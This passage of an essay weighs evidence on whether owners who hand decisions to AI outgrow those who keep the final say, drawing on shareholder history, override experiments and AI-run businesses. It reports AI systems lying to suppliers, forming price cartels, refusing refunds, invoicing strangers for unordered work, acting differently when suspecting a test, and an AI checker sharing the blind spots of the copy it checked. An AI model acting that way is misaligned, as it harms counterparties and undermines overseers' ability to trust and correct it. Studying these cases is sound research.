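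Competition has helped founders do this. Londero, in *How Are Shareholder Rights Evolving*, reports that the proportion of countries allowing shares with unequal votes rose from 44 percent in 2020 to 60 percent in 2024, partly because countries want to attract new listings. Davis adds that almost half of the technology companies that have gone public since 2020 have such shares. Investors still buy the shares with fewer votes. Some may believe the founder is worth giving up votes for, but others have little choice, because their retirement savings are in funds that must buy whatever is in the index.

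### Savers who stopped choosing

The clearest measurement of how much owners can lose by making their own decisions comes from small investors. In 2000, Brad Barber and Terrance Odean published a study of 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker. Between 1991 and 1996, the fifth of households that traded most earned 11.4 percent a year after costs, while the fifth that traded least earned 18.5 percent and the market returned 17.9 percent. At those rates, $10,000 would grow in six years to about $19,100 for the most active traders and $27,700 for the least active.

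That is a gap of seven points, and it recurs every year, as premise 3 requires. But the two groups earned about the same before trading costs. The busy traders lost money mostly by trading so often, at a time when buying one share and selling another was expensive. An investor who kept the right to change her mind but rarely used it lost almost nothing. The cost of acting on one's own judgement therefore depended on the technology of the time, and the same habits would probably cost less now that many American brokers charge no commission.

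Many savers responded by no longer choosing shares themselves. Index funds have been open to ordinary savers since 1976 and have beaten most funds that pick their investments, largely because they charge so little. Institutional investors of all kinds now hold 47 percent of the world's listed shares, according to the OECD (2025). *Corporate ownership and concentration*, by Medina, de la Cruz and Tang, describes ownership as concentrating again among large institutions, particularly those that follow an index.

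A saver in an index fund delegates twice, to the company's managers, who run the business, and to the fund's managers, who vote on who sits on the company's board. According to Davis, three fund companies, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together own about a quarter of the average American corporation. In 2021 their votes helped a tiny investment firm called Engine No. 1, which thought Exxon was adapting too slowly to climate change, get three directors elected to Exxon's board. But the savers whose money they managed had not asked for this, and most could not have stopped it.

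Funds have little reason to use their votes vigorously. Suppose a fund holds $10 billion of a company's shares and charges savers 0.05 percent a year. If it spends months improving the company and the shares rise by 1 percent as a result, the savers gain $100 million and the fund gains $50,000 a year in fees. American banks were in a similar position in the 1960s, when they managed large shareholdings for their customers and some writers feared that the banks would take over industry. Cheffins and Bank explain that this didn't happen because a bank that bought shares to control companies risked earning less than rivals that diversified, and so losing its customers. When the banks disliked a company's managers, they usually sold the shares.

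This part of the record most resembles the argument about AI. Savers handed over decisions because it paid, competition discouraged the funds from directing companies on their behalf, and much capital ended up with owners who have no influence over it. A saver can withdraw her money at any time, and Fama and Jensen count each withdrawal from a fund as a small takeover because it removes assets from the managers' control. But if she moves from one index fund to another, the same companies keep the same capital and only the voting rights move to the new fund.

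### Which conditions would hold with AI managers

Owners generally delegated when it was profitable and kept the power to dismiss the people they delegated to, though some of the largest owners never gave up control. One reason owners delegated was that managers knew more than they did, and a capable AI would widen that gap. A firm that insisted on a human chief executive might lose much more than Danish firms did when family members ran them.

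Dismissal could also become easier, because an AI has no contract to pay out and no friends on the board. An owner could replace it in an afternoon if a rival system were available and could learn the business quickly. Replacing it would be harder if the firm had come to depend on the information one AI had built up, as Hart's mine depended on its manager. Takeovers discipline managers because the bidder would run the company differently, but if every bidder would install the same AI, a takeover would change little except who received the dividends.

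The separation between managing and checking is less secure. Human directors could check an AI's proposals only if they understood them, so the checking would probably fall to another AI. Fama and Jensen think outside directors check properly because their own careers would suffer if the company failed. An AI has no career to protect, and if it is a copy of the system it is checking, the two may make the same mistakes or cover for each other. Owners could reduce this risk by using AIs from different developers. They would also need new incentives, because neither legal penalties nor financial rewards have an obvious effect on an AI. Ma and Shleifer note that Berle and Means looked mainly to the law to stop managers from enriching themselves, while Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in 1976, put more weight on private arrangements such as financial incentives.

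Owners could still tell from the share price that an AI was losing their money, but the price is much less useful to an owner who wants something besides money. If Clara's AI made excellent profits by hauling cattle, the price of her firm would rise, and no activist or bidder would see a reason to step in. The power to dismiss managers has protected shareholders' wealth much better than their other wishes, and the same would be true of the power to dismiss an AI that earned well.

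Human managers also retire, fall ill and die. Even when a large company's shareholders are passive, its board has to choose a new chief executive every few years, and each choice gives owners a chance to step in. An AI could stay in charge indefinitely. The release of a new version might give owners a similar chance, unless they had told the system to update itself.

Controlling owners may lose the advantage that founders seem to have in running their own companies, but they will keep their votes. Musk could go on directing SpaceX even if an AI would run it better, for as long as the company could survive the disadvantage. If he instead handed every decision to an AI, the other shareholders would have no way to take those decisions back.

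## Experiments on overruling algorithms

Shareholders can dismiss a manager, but unlike Ruth on Fridays, they rarely correct individual decisions, so their history shows little about what each correction costs. Researchers have measured that cost for algorithms, usually by comparing results when people could overrule a program with results when they could not. Overruling often had a cost in these studies, as Premise 3 requires, although some overrides made money. The people overruling the programs were employees and doctors rather than owners.

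### What overruling cost

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a test at a car parts retailer. A program had recommended removing 4,397 products from the shelves of particular stores. The merchants who choose the company's stock could normally overrule the program and keep a product. For each product, the experiment made a random 15 percent of the stores follow the program and let the merchants decide for the rest. The merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77 percent. But the merchants did better than the program on products whose sales were still growing, and did worse only on mature and declining ones. This may be because a program that learns from past sales has little data on new products.

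Overruling was also associated with worse results in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay. Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25 percent longer.

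Hoffman and colleagues then compared 445 managers, who made about 91,000 hires with the test in place. They counted an exception when a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions open to them. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for 6 to 7 percent less time. When a manager hired a red applicant and, in a later month, a green one who had been available all along, the green hire stayed roughly 14 percent longer on average.

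These managers were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions. The data also leave out job offers, so some apparent exceptions were hires made after better-rated applicants had said no. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs. They also checked whether managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. Where firms recorded output per hour, exceptions did not raise it. They caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs, or when the manager will supervise the person hired.

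### When people knew something the program didn't

A later experiment by the same lead researchers had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that merchants at a spare-parts chain raised profits by 4.92 percent compared with full automation. This time the merchants adjusted the sales forecast, which an inventory algorithm then used to plan the stock. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants.

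Kesavan and colleagues work out when such adjustments make a forecast better. If *ε* is the program's error and *η* is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the error that remains is

var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

Whenever the merchant adjusts for no good reason, she adds her own noise, var(*η*). She reduces the total variance only if her adjustments offset the program's errors strongly enough, that is, if cov(*ε*, *η*) is below −½ var(*η*). A merchant who knows something useful can therefore still make a forecast worse by adjusting too much. At the chain, var(*η*) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, so the merchants lowered the variance by roughly 1,770.

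The fifth of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97 percent of the extra profit, and the merchants lost money on some low-margin products. Yet they had adjusted the forecasts for about four-fifths of established products, whether the margins were high or low. They cut the average squared error of the forecasts by more than half for growing products, which were only 3 percent of the total, but made no difference for established ones. If Ruth's firm is similar, she could skip most of her reviews and keep nearly all the benefit.

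The two experiments differ in where human judgement came in. In the first, merchants could cancel the program's recommendation, and in the second they corrected its sales forecasts and left the rest of the calculation to it. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* gives some evidence that this difference matters. In its laboratory experiment and field study, forecasts were more accurate when an algorithm learned how much weight to give human judgement than when people adjusted its output afterwards. Ruth might therefore do better by telling her AI what she knows and letting it decide again. But the AI then has the final say unless she can still refuse its answer.

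A veto may also be worth keeping because it can prevent rare disasters, which an experiment on ordinary trading could easily miss. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall a textbook that automatic pricing pushed to $23 million, and a pricing error that put thousands of products on sale for a penny, costing many small sellers up to £100,000. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms price the vast majority of products at the online retailer Zalando, but managers still watch them and can step in. If keeping the final say prevented one loss of 40 percent every fifty years, it would be worth about one percentage point of growth a year.

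### When the program is better than its reviewer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before any of today's models existed. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap in average performance divided by the usual spread of performance. People and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23.

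That average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI classified birds correctly 73 percent of the time and people 81 percent, while people with the AI's advice reached 90 percent. With fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73 percent of the time, but people alone scored 55 percent and people with advice 69 percent. Giving people the final say on the reviews therefore lowered accuracy by four percentage points, whereas doing without the AI would have lowered it by eighteen.

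In more than 95 percent of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, as Ruth does. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more of her reviews will be of the kind that reduced accuracy. She could avoid the loss by learning to agree with her AI, but then her approval would be only formal authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Most of the experiments also asked people to choose from a fixed list. When the task was to write or design something, people and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.19. That gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but it differed clearly from the loss on decisions. Much of an owner's work, such as planning a new line of business, is closer to writing or designing than to choosing from a list.

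*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows that experts can fail to benefit from good advice. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients, with or without an AI's estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, a program from 2019, was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, judged by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists. Yet seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' assessments on average. The estimates helped when they gave a disease a very low probability, but made assessments worse when they were uncertain. The clinical history, which was not available to the AI, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

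The radiologists moved towards the AI's view but combined it badly with their own. The model that best fits their answers gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own judgement 0.88, where an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1. When the AI's evidence alone justified multiplying the odds of disease by eight, they multiplied them by only about 1.7. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both were based on the same X-ray. A perfect combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists.

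Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues find that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, depending on how certain the AI's prediction is. Ruth could write a similar rule for her firm, much as Gans recommends, and overrule nothing on Fridays. Uncertainty may matter in business forecasting too. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) treats uncertainty and how far ahead a forecast looks as critical to whether people should intervene in a retailer's predictions. The radiologists' advantage could also shrink. The AI lacked patients' clinical histories because privacy rules and practical obstacles made them hard to collect for training, and a model that could read them would have much of the information the radiologists had.

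### Computer-assisted chess

Human help has become less valuable in chess over about two decades. Around 2005, programs became so strong that comparing them with the best players was no longer interesting, according to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*. Players in "freestyle" tournaments could then consult any program. ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) reports that the winning team relied on Hydra, a program with its own special-purpose hardware, and that a strong human player who had written his own program came second.

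*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from those tournaments, played between 2005 and 2008, with about as many by programs alone in the same years. It evaluates the moves with Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013. Teams of people and computers took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's top move, but they did slightly worse than the programs on the size of their errors. People therefore still seemed to add something after programs had become better than them at chess, though the advantage depended on the measure.

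In correspondence chess, players may use programs and think for days about each move. Players drew 119 of the 136 games in the 32nd world championship, according to a press report on Slashdot. According to the chess blog 200 Open Games (2023), only one of the 17 wins came from ordinary play, and one opponent gave a knight to the eventual champion, Jon Edwards. In the next final, which began in 2022, the first 126 games to finish were all draws. There is no exact date when human help stopped being useful, but its effect, which was visible in the late 2000s, had almost disappeared from top-level results by the early 2020s.

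Computing power still made a difference. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards blames Russia's poor result in a team championship mainly on sanctions that kept its players from buying powerful machines. Some players think people still contribute. One participant in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* describes looking for mistakes in published opening theory that programs don't easily spot, then steering opponents into them.

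The draws could hide a small benefit or a small harm from human involvement, because a slight advantage isn't enough to beat an opponent who defends perfectly. The Spectator explains that the organisers of a championship for programs get round this by starting games from unbalanced positions. Everyone in correspondence chess has both a person and a program, so the results don't show whether the program would do better alone. A player can also take days over a move and follow the program's advice nearly every time without being penalised, whereas a trucking firm that took days over each contract would lose business.

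Chess players can still direct the style of play without improving its strength. 200 Open Games notes that most positions leave a surprising amount of leeway, so players can choose the kind of game they want while the program keeps their moves sound. This does little harm to their results because many moves lead to the same draw. A firm may have less room for such choices if its rivals take every extra dollar of profit.

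### From a bad override to a growth gap

All these studies scored people against a goal fixed in advance, such as profit, time in a job or agreement with specialists. They measure how much worse the results are when people use their own judgement about how to reach a goal, but they leave out the owner's choice of goals. If Ruth cancels her cattle contracts because she dislikes hauling live animals, an experiment on profits would count her decision as a mistake, even though she got what she wanted.

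Hoffman and colleagues' model of hiring makes the difference clear. A manager's satisfaction with a new worker is

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*,

where *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else the manager likes about the applicant, and *k* is the weight the manager puts on it. They call *k* bias or error, which is reasonable for an employee. If the owner did the hiring, *b* could include things she truly wants, such as giving jobs to people from her town, and the same choice would be a way of directing her firm. A faithful AI that carried out this wish would give up the same profit, so the loss doesn't belong in the cost of review.

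Even when a loss is caused purely by bad judgement, its effect on an owner's growth depends on how much the firm's capital earns, how much she reinvests and how much of the profit depends on decisions that people overrule. Suppose overrides cut the profits of a whole firm by 5.77 percent, although Kesavan and Kushwaha measured this only for products that the program wanted to remove. If the firm's capital earns 10 percent a year and the owner reinvests all of it, her annual growth falls by 0.58 percentage points. In the two-type model, directing owners' share of all capital would then take about 510 years to fall from 95 percent to half. If capital earned 30 percent, the gap would be 1.7 points and the decline would take 170 years. If only a tenth of the firm's profit depended on decisions that people overrule, the gap would be a tenth as large. With the 4.92 percent gain in the later experiment,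 directing owners would grow faster than the others.

The other results are harder to convert into money. Employees who leave sooner cost a firm money, but how much depends on what it spends on recruiting and training. A large Hedges' *g* may be worth nothing to the firm if the task is trivial.

The measured losses could overstate how much an owner must lose by reviewing her AI's decisions, since a sensible owner would stop overruling it where she kept losing. They could also understate it, because these experiments mostly compare the quality of decisions. They barely measure the contracts an owner loses by being slow, or the plans that an AI can't get approved because nobody understands them. The programs they tested did narrow jobs like sorting applicants or reading X-rays. None of the experiments tested a person's veto over the AI models of 2025 or 2026, which could do much more of a manager's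 work.

The experiments also don't cover the decisions an owner has most reason to keep. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (2019) points out that frequent short-term forecasts leave little time for human review and benefit little from it, because less money depends on each one. An owner who followed that advice would let the algorithm set daily stock levels and keep decisions such as whether to build a second depot. Researchers can randomise thousands of stocking decisions in a few months, but a firm the size of Ruth's might decide about a new depot only twice in a decade.

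## Observations of businesses that hand decisions to AI

Since 2025 several companies have let an AI run a whole business, including the large decisions that the override experiments leave out. If premise 2 already held, these businesses should be growing faster than ones whose owners keep the final say, but almost all of them have lost money. However, none of the trials ran the same business with and without an owner's review, so they are better evidence of whether an AI can run a business at all than of how much an owner's review affects growth.

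### Project Vend

For Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. A version of Claude called Claudius ran it, finding products, setting prices and dealing with customers. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in a second phase, with newer models and better tools, loss-making weeks became rare and the business expanded to New York and London.

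Claudius never controlled the shop's money. Anthropic gave it no way to pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before each purchase. People also stocked the shelves and stopped some bad decisions. Claudius and its AI manager were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

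One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. Under Premise 3, checking is a cost, but here the benefits outweighed it. But Claudius did the checking, so Clara could get the same benefit without reviewing anything.

Supervision by a second AI worked less well. Anthropic appointed an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which is a risk whenever an AI checks a copy of itself.

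It is hard to tell how much of the shop's recovery came from better AI, because the tools and instructions changed along with the models, and employees got tired of pressing for discounts. Outsiders could still exploit the system. Wall Street Journal reporters testing one of the machines manipulated the AI into giving away the machine's entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

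### A shop, a café and 22 start-ups

Andon Labs then opened larger businesses on the premise of "no human decision-makers", as Fortune (2026) puts it. The company signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, and gave an AI called Luna $100,000, a company card and the task of making a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices, opening hours and staff. Five months later, an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found that $60,000 was left and that sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

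People kept more control than the premise suggests. The reporter noted that people still had to approve Luna's decisions, and Andon Labs is the legal employer of the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes the case of an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he were running the store and the AI had a checklist. Like an overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, Luna seems to have had more formal authority than real authority.

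The company's café in Stockholm has a similar history. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that an AI called Mona received a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). By September both the café and the shop were losing money. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's account, mentions high rents and wages and says Andon Labs expects both businesses to become profitable as models improve.

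That expectation has some support. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its AI agents had made a meaningful profit, even though people regularly stepped in to help. Only a few months later, by the end of that year, the best models could run an office vending machine at a profit, though that is a much simpler business than a shop.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think of their own business ideas and try to make money from them in the real world. Each of fifteen businesses started with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours, according to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a machine-written summary from December. Together they made twelve sales and lost $2,742, or 18 percent of their capital. The five businesses run by Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the sales and lost an average of $203 each. The five run by GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the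 least, $89 each, because the AI avoided spending money on advertisements.

People at first kept even less control in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and the instruction to make as much money as they could. In 72 hours they earned nothing from customers, spent about $360 of their money and used about $2,800 worth of computing. After one model, Qwen 3.8, reached the limits on its email accounts, it started sending strangers invoices because the payment company would deliver them. It billed them $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs halted the AI and cancelled the invoices after recipients complained. An owner who reviewed nothing might have found out much later.

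Three days is too short to judge a start-up. Most human founders would also have made a loss by then, and new shops with high rents often lose money in their first months. An established firm with its own customers would be a better test, and in July 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI announced a plan for such a test.

### Skyfall's plan and AI management for sale

Skyfall intends to buy a small software or e-commerce company for up to $1 million. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that Skyfall's AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. IBTimes UK's *AI Is Coming for CEOs' Jobs Next* (2026) also lists hiring. People would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes. Skyfall aims to double revenue within six months and promises to publish any failures.

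This is close to full delegation, and the company's earlier accounts would provide a baseline. But revenue is a poor measure for premise 2, because an AI could double it by selling goods for less than they cost, which would shrink the owner's capital. New owners also tend to change a company in several ways at once. Even a large rise in profit wouldn't show how much Skyfall would have lost by letting a person veto the AI's decisions.

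Some people already pay for a similar service. Ben Cera's company Polsia builds and runs online businesses for $50 a month and 20 percent of their revenue. In Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*, Cera says that Polsia was earning at a rate of almost $800,000 a year less than two months after its launch. That money comes from customers, most of whose businesses could still be losing money. But it suggests that some owners will switch to an AI manager before anyone has shown that doing so is profitable.

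### Simulated vending machines and live trading

Simulations let researchers give an AI full control at little risk and repeat the trial many times. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), AI models ran a simulated vending machine. The best models of the time made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed after it forgot an order or misread a delivery date. In a harder successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and trades for a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the results as of late September and some of the ways the models made money.

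| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six games against rivals |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

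Progress has been fast. Grok 4.3 ended the year with $35, and Grok 4.7 with about three hundred times as much. The computing for a year's trading cost $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so both would have made a good profit after paying for it. But a vending machine can use only a little capital, so Clara can infer little from a thirtyfold return on $500 about how fast a $10 million trucking firm could grow.

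The models' conduct matters for premise 5. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about a fifth lower than the prices it had really paid. Some owners would be happy with that and others would be horrified, but an owner who looked only at the bank balance would never find out. The most profitable model in the table was also the most honest, so at least in this simulation, owners didn't have to choose between honesty and profit.

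Models may also behave differently when they infer that they are being tested. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in the simulation, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled details of the paper behind the benchmark, treated complaints and failing suppliers as likely traps, and ordered too little at a time to get wholesale prices. The same model made most of the sales in Andon Labs' trial with real businesses, so its rank in the simulation may be a poor guide to how it would run a firm.

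In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 ran a live trading contest called Alpha Arena, in which six AI models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. The models decided what to buy, how much to bet and how much to borrow, while people chose the instructions and the list of assets. After about two and a half weeks, Qwen3 Max had gained 22 percent and DeepSeek 5 percent. The other four had lost between 31 and 63 percent, and the combined $60,000 had shrunk to about $43,000.

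Newer models might do much better. The larger problem is that the results of a few weeks of trading with borrowed money depend heavily on luck. Other owners might still copy the lucky winners, as Alchian would have expected.

### Where people still matter

Research firms and software companies, where AI is most useful, still depend on people for some decisions. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a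 bad trait in an AI that must decide whether to accept its owner's correction.

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. "Steer or contribute" could cover anything from a one-line request to a complete rewrite, so the figure doesn't show how much people improved or delayed the result.

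Even companies that sell AI agents often assume that a person will choose the goals. In *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company*, Masad (2026) presents the vision of Replit, a maker of software agents, in which people set a company's direction and agents do the work. An owner like Ruth could run such a firm.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman without training in software engineering who used AI agents to build a system for a healthcare practice. The system handles scheduling and payroll and helps with note-taking. One agent wrote the code and others reviewed it. She approved the plan for each feature, tried the result on a private test site and decided what went live. She also decided which lessons the agents could store for later. The agents had no access to live data.

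The arrangement let her keep the final say while building something she could not have built alone. It worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page did what she wanted, but less well for things she could only read about in the system's own reports. Some monitors confirmed that steps in a backup had taken place but not that a usable backup existed. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so it would show 100 percent if six checks passed and four never ran. Another monitor treated a long task as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

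Ferris and Bonilla didn't measure how long her approvals took or what the practice would have gained by skipping them, and one case can't show how common her experience is. But it suggests that the time review takes depends a great deal on what an owner reviews. Ferris and Bonilla cite a developer whose team went from a few hundred lines of new code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after it began using agents. Reading all of that code would take a lot of time every week, whereas approving each release might not.

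They also cite an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage disappeared when people later had to extend the program without the agent. This matters for premise 4 because an owner who takes back the final say after years of delegating might have the same trouble with her firm.

### Growth among firms that use AI

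Surveys and company accounts cover far more capital than these trials and show modest effects so far. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not grown. *Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 study by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, so few can have handed it their firm's strategy.

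Other studies find larger benefits. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in 2026 that adopting AI raised labour productivity at European firms by about 4 percent. But this gain could be a one-off, and premise 2 requires a difference in growth every year.

In a 2024 study of American companies during the 2010s, Tania Babina and colleagues did find that companies that hired more AI specialists grew faster. A typical difference in hiring was associated with roughly 20 percent more growth in sales over eight years, or about two percentage points a year, the same as the gap between Ruth and Clara. However, the extra growth came mainly from new products, and the study measured AI by counting employees with AI skills. Those companies were hiring people to make decisions about AI, which is quite different from leaving decisions to it.

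Fast-growing firms may also adopt AI sooner. Suppose that half of all firms grow by 10 percent a year and half by 2 percent, and that AI has no effect on either group. If 60 percent of the fast-growing firms and 20 percent of the slow ones adopt it, adopters will grow by 8 percent on average and the rest by 4.7 percent, a gap of more than three percentage points that AI did not cause. This bias is a real risk, because Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms were more likely to use AI. Aldasoro and colleagues tried to avoid it by predicting each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms, and Babina and colleagues by using companies' links to universities that were strong in AI research.

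Kristina McElheran and colleagues found in 2025 that American manufacturers became less productive soon after they adopted AI, although early adopters that survived later grew faster. Any firms that AI had ruined would be missing from the later figures. Among older factories, about a third of the initial loss came from abandoning structured ways of managing production, so giving up human routines too soon may reduce productivity. But the data end in 2021, and a factory can give up those routines without letting an AI make its decisions.

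All of these studies would put Ruth and Clara in the same group, because both use AI. A survey that records only whether a firm uses AI can't measure the growth gap between them, even if the researchers account for selection perfectly. Counting the tasks the AI performs wouldn't be enough either, because Ruth's AI might do more of the work than Clara's and still need Ruth's approval for the largest decisions.

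### People who let a chatbot decide

The evidence is better on individuals who hand over personal decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, or to judge or act in ways that did not fit their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

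The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. Some people asked what to say to a romantic partner at every step and seem to have sent the AI's messages word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, since the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed too.

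These rates count conversations, so they don't show what share of owners have stopped directing their capital. They also don't account for wealth, and one person with a large fortune matters more to the argument than a thousand people with small savings. Most of the study measures the potential for harm, because the researchers rarely saw what people did after the conversation. The users were also not competing, so people who wrote their own messages to a partner, for example, were at no competitive disadvantage to those who let Claude write them.

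By Sharma and colleagues' definition, a person can follow an AI's advice on everything and still be empowered, if her beliefs are accurate and her actions fit her values. By that standard, Clara would lose no power by never reviewing her AI's decisions, provided it was a faithful delegate and she knew what it was doing.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which may be the finding most relevant to owners. If owners also enjoy having an AI make difficult decisions for them, some will give up the final say even when doing so slows their growth. Sharma and colleagues worry instead about competition. They expect people to compete first against teams of people and AI. If the winning teams are ones whose members no longer act on their own values, important work could drift away from what people want while a human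 is still nominally in charge.

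## Evidence from governments and armed forces

Clara can reinvest what her AI earns, but officials control assets they don't own and can't reinvest their authority to gain more of it. A mayor whose AI runs the city well, for example, does not get a second city to run. Competition can still favour officials who leave decisions to AI, through elections, promotion, budgets, war and states copying one another, though most of these routes are slow.

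### How competition reaches officials

Suppose that officials who keep the final say win re-election half the time, and officials who leave everything to AI win 55 percent of the time. Elections come every four years, and challengers are split between the two types in the same proportion as officeholders. The share *r* of offices held by officials who keep the final say then falls by 0.05*r*(1 − *r*) at each election. This is the selection term of the two-type model with a gap of 1.25 points a year, and the share would take about 240 years to fall from 95 percent to half. Five points is a generous guess, because voters respond to party and to the state of the economy, and some might vote against a mayor because an AI was making the decisions.

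Promotion can work faster, since a ministry may promote the people whose departments hit their targets. But there are few senior posts, and those who make the appointments may value loyalty more than results.

Budgets are the closest thing governments have to compounding capital, because a programme that shows results gets more money and can then show more results, until other departments object. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which American forces use to plan strikes, may be an example. According to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*, the company's technology chief said that AI let those forces carry out more than twice as many strikes a day with far fewer analysts. That figure comes from the company selling the system, but the Pentagon did announce in a March 2026 memo that Maven would become a permanent programme.

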